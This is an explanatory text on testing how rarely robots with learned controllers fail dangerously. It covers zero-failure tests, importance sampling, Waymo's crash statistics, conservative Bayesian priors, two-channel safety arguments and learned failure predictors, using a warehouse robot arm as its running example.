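Testers can also use importance sampling on hardware, but it helps little in a zero-failure test. It makes the test more sensitive to the danger they expect but less sensitive to any other. For example, if 5% of carts are overfull and seem the most dangerous, the testers could use them in half of the trials. A failure on an overfull cart would then have a weight of 0.1, and a failure on any other cart a weight of 1.9. In a test of about 300 carts, only about 150 would be ordinary ones. If the arm has no failures on those, the test supports an upper bound of only 2% on the failure probability for ordinary carts, which make up 95% of the arm's work.

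### Searching for failures

Engineers can also use simulation to search for failures, which is called *falsification*. An optimisation program changes the simulated conditions step by step to bring the arm closer to a collision, for example by moving a worker's path a few centimetres at a time. The program stops when it finds a collision or runs out of time.

A search does not estimate a failure rate, because the program chooses runs that are likely to cause collisions instead of sampling them at random from the profile. Finding ten collisions in 1,000 runs therefore does not mean the failure probability is 1%, and finding none does not support an upper bound. Searches also tend to explore only part of the region where failures occur, since a program that has found one way to cause a collision may keep finding variations of it.

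A search may be the best use of a simulator for the arm's developers, though. They can replay each simulated collision on hardware with dummies, discard those caused by errors in the simulator, and repair the policy before the formal test. Repairs that reduce the arm's failure rate from one in 200 carts to one in 1,000 cut its chance of failing that test from 78% to 26%, so the developers are much less likely to need a second test. If the search reveals a condition that occurs in the warehouse but is missing from the profile, the testers should add it.

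### DNV's certification method

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, helped develop a method that combines a search with importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics, and DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the method for a wider audience. The method starts with a set of conditions that a simplified model classes as safe, then uses a more realistic simulator to estimate how often they lead to failure.

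1. *Find.* A statistical model predicts from the runs so far where safe conditions end and failures begin. The computer usually chooses its next run near that boundary, where the prediction is uncertain, and occasionally chooses one at random. It then draws a simple shape around the predicted failure region.
2. *Target.* The computer draws a fraction a of the test runs from that region and the rest from the operational profile. This mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − a).
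3. *Certify.* The computer calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from the weighted failures.

With a permitted risk of error β, the bound after N runs is

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted result, with each safe run counting as zero, V is the variance of those results, and W is the largest possible weight.

The mixture and the last term protect against a missed failure region. In the example with the unknown fault, drawing half of the runs from the profile would limit the weight of a failure on the left to 2. A test of 1,000 runs would still have less than a 2% chance of including such a failure. But the last term alone would be 1.7% at 95% confidence, so the testers could not claim a failure probability close to one in 100,000. The 480 runs that gave a good estimate are therefore far too few for a guarantee. Even a 1% claim takes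 more than 860 failure-free runs with this formula, compared with 299 in a zero-failure test.

The method is more useful when some runs fail and testers want a bound close to the true rate. Dietrich and colleagues first tried it on a simulated car that had to brake behind another. The car could brake at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model, but at only 3 in the more realistic one. The true failure probability was about 0.85%, and the failures lay in a narrow strip at the edge of the supposedly safe conditions. With ten times as many runs, the new bound came roughly ten times closer to the true value, whereas a bound from plain sampling came about three times closer.

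The second test used a simulated drone that had to stay between two heights. After a million runs, with a permitted one-in-a-million risk of error, the new method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the probability of failure, and plain sampling gave 1.43%. The true value was about 1.37%. The gain was small, partly because the predicted failure region missed some failures and only 15% of the runs came from that region. In both tests the true failure probability was about 1%, which plain sampling can also estimate well, so the tests do not show how the method performs when failures are much rarer.

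Both tests took place entirely in simulation. DNV says the guarantee depends on a simulator that represents the real system well enough and on the right operating conditions. For the arm, the testers would still have to add an allowance for the sim-to-real gap and justify it with physical trials.

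## Failure rates too low to establish by testing

Simulation alone cannot show how rarely the real arm fails, so testers need many hours on real robots to support a claim of a very low failure rate. The 1% claim takes 25 hours, but it allows up to 0.12 dangerous contacts an hour. Machine safety standards typically set a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is 120,000 times stricter.

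### From trials to hours

For rates this low, testers usually count hours instead of trials. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running t hours without one is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure, just as showing that the failure probability per trial is no higher than p takes about 3/p trials without one.

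| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | One robot, running without pause | 100 robots, running without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 125 days |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

Three million hours is 36 million carts. If the test allows one failure, it needs 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years with 100 robots.

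The warehouse's own target of one dangerous contact a year is much less strict, but still demanding if the policy has to meet it without the light-barrier stop. To show that it does, the testers would need about 72,000 carts without a failure, which would take 250 days of continuous running or three years of ordinary shifts.

Adding robots shortens the test only if they all run the same version under the same conditions and their failure rate does not change with age. Running a hundred arms for 3.4 years would provide the required hours, but would not detect a gearbox fault that starts in the sixth year.

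### Butler and Finelli on life testing

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper is best known for calculating how long it takes to establish by testing the low failure rates that aircraft need. In a *life test*, engineers run n identical units, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures. If the mean time to failure is μ hours, the test takes μr/n hours on average.

Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which requires a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even a test that stops at the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units, and the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten. They add that stopping at the first failure leaves a very large risk of a wrong verdict. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times the average time to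 the first failure.

They also considered *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's failure rate from its history of failures and repairs, and concluded that these models do not reduce the required testing nearly enough.

Testing faster than real time can help when a system seldom has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate the test time for the same requirement if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. The test would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives an input a day, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They warn that these figures are optimistic, because a system with infrequent inputs usually takes longer to process each one, and someone must also check the answers.

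The arm's light-barrier stop could be tested much faster than it is used. Someone steps within reach about three times an hour, so three million hours of use contain nine million crossings. A test rig that interrupts the beam every ten seconds would produce that many in 2.9 years instead of 342, and ten rigs would need less than four months. Such a test would miss failures caused by years of dust and vibration. Hardware tests of the policy cannot be sped up in the same way, because the arm cannot unload a real cart much faster than it does in use.

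### What a run without failures predicts

A manager may want to know how long the arm will probably continue to run without hurting anyone, given that it has already done so for some time. Littlewood and Strigini answered this in their 1993 paper for an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate.

They assume a constant failure rate λ and give every possible value of λ the same weight before the test. A robot with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem reduces the weight of each rate by that factor. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt) for a known λ, so the observer averages this over all the possible rates:

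∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t), integrating from λ = 0 to infinity.

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so an observer who has seen t₀ hours without a failure can give only even odds of another t₀ hours without one. After 25 hours without a dangerous contact, the arm has a 50% chance of avoiding one for the next 25 hours, but only a 24% chance for the next 80 hours, or two working weeks. For a 95% chance, it must already have run without a failure for 19 times as long as the period ahead, which is 38,000 hours for a year of single shifts (2,000 hours).

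The result depends on the failure rate staying constant and on the test matching the conditions of use. It also depends on giving every possible rate equal weight before the test, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. Rates between 100 and 200 failures an hour get 100 times as much weight as rates between zero and one, although nobody would expect a robot arm to hit someone that often. Giving equal weight to each tenfold range of rates instead produces no usable prediction after a test without failures.

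With their equal weights, the observer is 95% sure that λ is below 3/t₀. The zero-failure test gives the same bound, but the two statements mean different things. Littlewood and Strigini say that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

They also show how strong those beliefs would have to be. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of surviving a million more. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test. The test added only four percentage points, so the observer held almost all of that confidence beforehand.

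Nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the failure detector limited what anyone could claim from them. Requirements had also become stricter in some fields. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a requirement 100 times stricter than a comparable one twenty years earlier.

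They also corrected later authors, who had often credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Others had used their argument to defend certifying aircraft software by its development process, a practice they had criticised.

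### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Self-driving cars have the longest published safety record of any robots that use learned software in public. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, how many miles would be enough to demonstrate that self-driving cars were safe.

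American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This calculation uses the zero-failure test and treats each mile as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles.

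A real fleet will probably have some deaths, and its developers will want to show that it is better than human drivers, not merely no worse. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the test that Kalra and Paddock describe needs about

n = λ × (z / (H − λ))² miles,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, n is about 5 billion miles. Even then, the fleet has only an even chance of passing, because half of all fleets with that true rate will have more deaths than expected. Raising the chance to 80% increases z to 2.49 and the distance to about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars more than 500 years. The term H − λ explains why these figures are so large. Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the distance.

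Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock therefore considered injury and crash rates testable, at least for a fleet with a near-perfect record, but they considered death rates practically untestable before the cars go on sale.

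Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, although developers keep changing the cars. They add that if a test car killed someone, the developers would have to redesign it, which could make the earlier miles obsolete as evidence. They also find that the 275 million miles could fall to 69 million or rise to 476 million, depending on how confident the assessor was before the road tests.

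Developers could try to reduce the test miles needed by counting something more frequent than crashes, such as *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues warn that this could mislead people and encourage companies to reduce disengagements instead of danger. A safety driver who has come to trust the car may intervene less often, even when an intervention is needed. An attendant who has come to trust the arm could likewise fail to press the emergency stop when it is needed.

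### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now has about 200 times the mileage Google had in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

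| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated here from the Poisson distribution. They treat the human rate as exactly known, so they account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the comparison.

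Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal rules require, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo then weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of all injury crashes.

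The comparison counts crashed vehicles per mile for both the fleet and human drivers. When two human-driven cars collide, both cars' miles are in the human total, so counting the collision only once understates the human rate. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.7 times as dangerous if its crashed vehicles were compared with the lower figure.

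Errors in the human benchmark could matter more than chance. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the expected number of human injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. That is still a large reduction, but it lies outside the interval in the table. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That estimate is the difference between the 1,024 expected crashes and Waymo's 183, and without the correction it would be a little over 500.

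The city figures raise another doubt, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and only 2.49 on the Los Angeles one. Waymo's rate is slightly lower in San Francisco (0.67) than in Los Angeles (0.86). Its cars may cope particularly well with dense traffic, or the two cities may record injuries differently. Waymo acknowledges evidence that underreporting varies from place to place.

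The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. Comparing Waymo with it is a fair way to test whether replacing average driving with Waymo's reduces injuries, but does not show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. Waymo says that nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers alone. The age of the cars explains little of the difference in injury claims. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

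Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five cities has much snow. Some of its cars drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to injure, though this does not affect the airbag figures. The company also conducts the analysis itself. It publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. However, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete.

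The results have been stable as the mileage has grown. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The figures are now 93% and 86%. Waymo also reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These are running totals, so each includes the earlier miles and does not independently confirm the earlier results. They also average over many software versions and may not describe the current one.

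### Which outcomes the data can settle

The evidence for a reduction in injury crashes overall is strong. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the 82% reduction, and none of the known problems would inflate it nearly that much. The serious-injury result is based on only three Waymo crashes, but even the low end of its interval is an 85% reduction.

For some types of crash, it remains uncertain whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had only 48% fewer rear-end collisions, which account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Waymo had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 13, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

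Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none over that distance, the upper confidence bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, but the three crashes in that category are too few to divide further.

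This may change before 11 billion miles, because that figure assumes an improvement of only 20%. Suppose Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the 2013 human rate, in line with its injury record. A test of 578 million miles that allows two deaths would then have an 87% chance of showing that Waymo's rate is below the human one. Waymo has already exceeded four million miles a week, and at that pace the fleet would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027. A proper test would also need to use the human death rate for the streets where Waymo drives and fix the number of permitted deaths in advance.

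At Kalra and Paddock's assumed speed of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time support an upper bound of one per 1.4 million hours, at 95% confidence. So driving on real roads can establish a rate below one per million hours, at least as an average over versions. But Waymo collected most of this evidence while operating a taxi service. Waymo says it uses the crash record as a check after deployment, and decides beforehand by other means whether a release is safe enough.

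### Hours for warehouse and humanoid robots

A thousand warehouse arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need more than five years to log 11 million hours. Published tests of learned policies are much smaller. The median test in Abuelsamen's survey would take 75 minutes at one arm's pace.

Robots in commercial use build up hours faster, but not every hour counts towards a safety claim. To calculate a failure rate, the operator must report the hours run and the number of dangerous contacts, not just how many robots were delivered or parcels moved. Hours that a robot spends behind a fence do not count towards a claim about the safety of people nearby. Hours in which a person steers a humanoid remotely do not count either, just as Waymo leaves out miles with a human driver.

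Failures are also harder to count in use than in a test. In the robot arm's test, force sensors in the dummies measure each blow. In the warehouse, where workers have no sensors, an operator may learn about a blow of 150 newtons only if someone reports it, and a worker with a bruise may not bother.

Suppose that 50 arms work for a year without a dangerous contact, and that the operator would have detected any that occurred. Their 100,000 hours support an upper bound of one dangerous contact in about 33,000 hours. For a humanoid fleet with 10,000 such hours, the upper bound would be one in about 3,300 hours, or one every 20 months for a robot working single shifts.

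A larger fleet gives a tighter bound for each robot but not for the fleet as a whole. After a year without a dangerous contact, the bound still allows an average of three contacts across the fleet in the following year, whether the fleet has 50 arms or 5,000.

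## Adding other evidence to the test results

The bounds so far are based only on trials and hours in service, but engineers usually know more about a robot. The arm's engineers, for example, may know that its light-barrier stop has a simple design and that independent reviewers found no fault in it. This knowledge should count as evidence of safety, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

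### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines a prior with the test results. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of the arm can claim only a 50% chance that it will repeat a failure-free period, but one with good reasons to trust the arm can claim a higher chance. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. When a test has produced no failures, the result depends heavily on that curve.

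In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can defend and assumes the worst case for the rest. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed a version that starts from the probability that a system has no faults.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the arm, with its light-barrier stop connected, has no dangerous design fault. If that is true, it will never hit anyone because of its design. The other 10% covers arms that do have a fault, with an unknown failure probability. Let x be the chance that such a faulty arm gets through the test without a failure. It then has a chance of x² of getting through two such periods. By Bayes' theorem, an arm that has survived the first period survives the second with probability

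(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

The assessor doesn't know x and so uses the value that makes this probability smallest. That value is 0.487, which gives a probability of 97.4%. In a test of 299 carts, an x of 0.487 corresponds to an arm that hits someone on one cart in 416. An arm that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed much less often would probably get through the next 299 carts too. Every other belief about the faulty arms gives a probability of at least 97.4%.

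The same method gives at least a 94% chance of surviving a further period five times as long, compared with 17% when the assessor starts from ignorance. The chance never falls below 90%, however far ahead the assessor looks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how strong the prior belief must be for different periods and levels of assurance.

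| Period ahead, relative to the failure-free period so far | Prior needed for a 90% chance of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The belief must be about the whole arm, including its stop. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a complex learned controller is free of dangerous faults. They find such confidence more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled place such as a factory. The belief also covers only design faults, so engineers must add the hardware failure rate separately.

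An assessor who cannot believe that the failure probability is zero can state a small limit instead, such as 90% confidence that the arm fails on at most one cart in 1,000. The calculation then can never support a failure probability below that limit, even after a billion carts without a failure. Bishop and colleagues consider this result neither useful nor credible. The assessor would need new evidence to justify a lower limit.

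### What a prior changed for self-driving cars

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used this method to show how a prior changes Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles. The figure falls to 69 million if an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

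The arithmetic is short. Let θ be the prior belief that the failure probability is at or below an ambitious goal ε, and let p be the limit the assessor wants to claim. The worst case puts the rest of the belief just above p. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the claim is true are at least

θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ.

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 90% sure that the goal is met starts at 9 to 1, so the evidence has to roughly double the odds to reach 95%. One who is 10% sure starts at 1 to 9, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 171.

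For the arm's 1% claim, suppose the goal is one failure in 10,000 carts. An assessor who is 90% sure that the arm meets this goal needs 76 carts without a failure, or a little over six hours. One who is 50% sure needs 296, almost the same as the 299 in the zero-failure test, and one who is 10% sure needs 517. The 95% is now the probability that this particular arm's failure rate is at or below 1%, and it is only as reliable as the assessor's prior. Many people misread an ordinary confidence level as this kind of probability.

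Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, the assessor with the 90% prior would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 243 million under the classical calculation. The requirement is so much larger because the worst case assumes that cars which meet the goal are nearly perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the tested cars do not meet it. If the prior belief is that the failure probability is exactly zero, any failure disproves it.

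Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is conservative for one question may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure of the one-in-10,000 goal has seen ten carts without a failure and wants to know the chance that the next one ends in a dangerous contact. The worst case puts the remaining 10% of belief on a failure rate of about 9.5%, which gives a chance of 0.38%. If the assessor then used the same prior to judge whether the arm meets the 1% claim, confidence in the claim would be 96%, and the arm would pass after 50 minutes of testing. But ten carts without a failure are fairly good evidence against a failure rate of 9.5% and almost no evidence against a rate of 1.1%. The correct worst case for this question gives 91% confidence, so the arm has not passed. Assessors therefore have to work out the worst case separately for each question.

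### Whether the prior carries the claim

A sceptic can object that the assessor has assumed most of the conclusion. In the 97.4% example, the assessor could already claim at least 90% before the test, so testing 299 carts added about seven percentage points. The same test supports only 83% with a prior of 50%, and 48% with a prior of 10%. The objection is stronger for predictions far ahead. In the last row of the table, the prior needed is almost the same as the resulting assurance.

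The objection is correct, and it applies to every claim that goes beyond the trials. With the conservative method, people only have to argue about a single number instead of a whole prior distribution. An assessor should report the result for several priors, so that a reader who doesn't accept 90% can see what claim is still supported.

Small doubts also matter more than many engineers expect. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examined a flawed informal argument they had met in practice: if an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, it must be safe to treat a limit of one in 1,000 as certain. The expert has said nothing about the other 1% of cases, in which the system might fail every time. With doubt x about a limit y, the chance of failure on the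 next demand could be as high as x + y − xy. Here that is about 1%, ten times the supposedly safe limit. A long run without failures removes most of this pessimism, because a system that always failed would have failed at once.

Records of earlier systems are the best source for a prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to have no safety faults after extensive use. Even to show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of such systems have a dangerous fault, the zero-failure formula requires 29 systems that have been used long enough to reveal any such fault and have shown none. Expensive development doesn't rule out serious faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control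 system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing by experiment whether confidence that software is fault-free leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2019 that justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars "remains an unsolved problem". It is probably also unsolved for a learned policy that unloads carts, but the light-barrier stop is a better candidate for such priors.

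### A separate safety channel

A *safety channel* is a separate, simple system that brings the robot to a safe state when the main controller makes an error. For the arm, it is the light-barrier stop. Multiplying the failure rates of the policy and the stop can understate how often both fail, because the same carts may be difficult for both. Suppose 1% of carts are difficult, and the policy and the stop each fail independently on 10% of those and on no others. Each then fails on one cart in 1,000, and multiplying those rates gives one in a million. But both actually fail together on one cart in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

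*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes a case in which the two channels' probabilities can be multiplied. It replaces the probability that the safety channel, here the stop, *fails* with the probability that it is *imperfect*, meaning that it has a fault that could make it fail dangerously. The stop either has such a fault or doesn't before the first cart arrives, so this cannot depend on which cart comes next. If the policy fails with probability pA and the stop is imperfect with probability pB, the probability of both is exactly pA × pB. The probability that the policy and the stop both fail is no higher, because an imperfect stop may still work on that cart.

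The assessor does not know pA or pB, though, and may doubt both for the same reason. If the engineers misunderstood how people approach the arm, they may have trained the policy badly and put the barrier in the wrong place. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assume that in those cases both channels always fail. With PA and PB as the assessor's average estimates for the remaining cases, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

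C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, works through an example in which PA and PB are both 10⁻³ and C is 10⁻⁵, the lowest common-cause figure that assessors may claim in Britain's nuclear industry. The result is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The chapter mixes rates per hour with rates per demand, so the example is best read as an illustration of the arithmetic.

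More than nine-tenths of that total comes from C, so making both channels ten times better would lower it only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes therefore set a minimum that more trials of the policy or a better proof of the stop cannot lower. They can come from shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of filtering false sensor readings in software that had no independent backup. The arm's policy and stop may share a power supply and brakes, and they probably share a risk assessment. If that assessment left out the possibility that someone might reach in from behind the cart, neither channel will protect that person.

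The earlier target for the warehouse was one dangerous contact in 24,000 carts, or one a year. Suppose the assessor puts PA at 1%, C at 10⁻⁵ and PB at 10%, which matches the 90% belief in the stop used above. The formula gives about 0.1% per cart, or 24 contacts a year. This figure averages two possibilities. The stop probably has no dangerous fault, in which case there will be hardly any contacts, but there is a 10% chance that it has such a fault and that there will be as many as 240 contacts a year. To meet the target, the assessor would have to be about 99.7% sure that the stop has no dangerous fault.

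The argument also works only if stopping is safe and can prevent every kind of contact the claim covers. Stopping the arm will not stop a parcel that is already falling, for example. A second channel can also trip when nothing is wrong, and if the arm halts every few minutes for no reason, someone may be tempted to tape over the sensor. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these unwanted activations separately, because two channels that can each stop a machine may stop it needlessly more often than one.

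The Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows how a separate safety channel can reduce the reliability required of the main one. Its primary protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but it had about 100,000 lines of code, and experts could not agree that it met this requirement. The reactor also had a much simpler hard-wired secondary system. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, a review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable for the primary system, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for the secondary one.

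### Learned failure predictors

Unlike a light barrier, a second neural network that monitors the camera images might detect that the arm is about to swing a parcel into someone already standing inside. Nobody would claim that such a *failure predictor* is perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument doesn't apply to it. Testers instead have to measure its *miss rate*, the share of the policy's failures that it does not predict in time.

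In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained failure predictors for a drone flying between obstacles and for a robot arm picking up mugs. They ran the drone's flight policy in 20,000 simulated rooms. They used half to train an initial range of predictors, and the other half to refine that range and calculate an upper bound on its error rate in new rooms of the same kind. The drone needs half a second to stop, so an alarm has to come that long before a crash.

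In simulation, the policy crashed in 25% of ordinary rooms and 51% of rooms with obstacles hidden behind others. The predictor was wrong in 10% of the ordinary rooms and 12.5% of the others, within the guaranteed limits of 12.8% and 15.4%. The researchers then made 15 real flights in each kind of room. The policy would have crashed on two flights in ordinary rooms and nine in rooms with hidden obstacles, and the predictor warned of all 11. It also stopped three flights that would have been safe. With the mugs, one predictor missed one of seven real failures, and its total error rate of 13.3% was slightly above its 13.0% limit, a difference that could easily be chance in 30 trials.

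If a predictor catches 11 crashes out of 11, its miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. As with the dummies' force sensors, testers need 59 real failures, all of them caught, to claim a miss rate of at most 5%. Trials in which the policy succeeds can reveal only false alarms, not misses. If the warehouse arm fails on 1% of carts, collecting 59 failures takes about 5,900 carts, or 20 days of continuous running. If it fails on one cart in 1,000, it takes nearly seven months. A better policy therefore makes its predictor harder to test. Testers can save time by provoking failures, but the miss rate they measure then applies only to provoked failures.

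Total error is a poor training goal when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure once 87.5% of runs succeed, even with unlimited data. On the warehouse arm, a predictor that never gave an alarm would be right on 99% of carts and miss every blow. Farid and colleagues therefore also bound the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. An alternative, *conformal prediction*, needs less data, but its guarantee is an average over all possible training sets. In Farid and colleagues' example, many individual predictors made this way were worse than the guaranteed level.

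If the policy fails on at most 1% of carts and the predictor misses at most 5% of those failures, then dangerous contacts happen on at most 0.05% of carts, assuming that the arm always stops in time after an alarm. The two rates can be multiplied even though the same carts may be difficult for both networks, because the testers measured the miss rate on the policy's own failures. But the combined claim has only 90% confidence, and a rate of 0.05% would still mean up to 12 dangerous contacts a year.

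### What a safety certificate covers

Manufacturers now sell robots with certified safety functions built around AI software. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* announced a fast industrial arm for use without a fence. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. According to the company, it has 47 safety functions, all certified at performance level d by the testing company SGS Fimko.

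At the warehouse arm's pace, level d allows a safety function at most one dangerous failure in 12 million carts. The certificate therefore concerns how reliably the robot slows or stops when its safety functions should act. The announcement gives no figure for how often the AI software would cause a collision without those functions.

A buyer can use such a certificate as evidence about the safety channel, but it often addresses only the smallest part of the risk. One failure in 12 million carts is far below the one in 100,000 that the textbook example allows for common causes. The Mantis certificate also covers only Part 1 of ISO 10218, so whoever installs the arm must still assess the risks of the gripper, the parcels and the people around it.

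### Staged release

Companies often begin with a few robots and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this *confidence bootstrapping*, because limited use provides the confidence for wider use. They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how fast a company may add robots.

The company first chooses what chance of a mishap it will accept, say 5%. The prior then determines how much more operation the record can support, called the *confidence horizon*. With a 92% prior belief that the arm and its stop have no dangerous fault, the horizon is five times the operation already completed. Two months of work by one arm without a dangerous contact therefore supports ten more arm-months, which could be five arms for two months. The table continues the plan in two-month stages. Its last column shows the maximum chance that any given arm's crew suffers the first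 dangerous contact in that stage, if the arms are equally exposed and all stop after one contact.

| Stage | Arms | Arm-months completed by the end | Greatest risk for one crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 1% |
| 3 | 30 | 72 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 180 | 432 | 0.03% |

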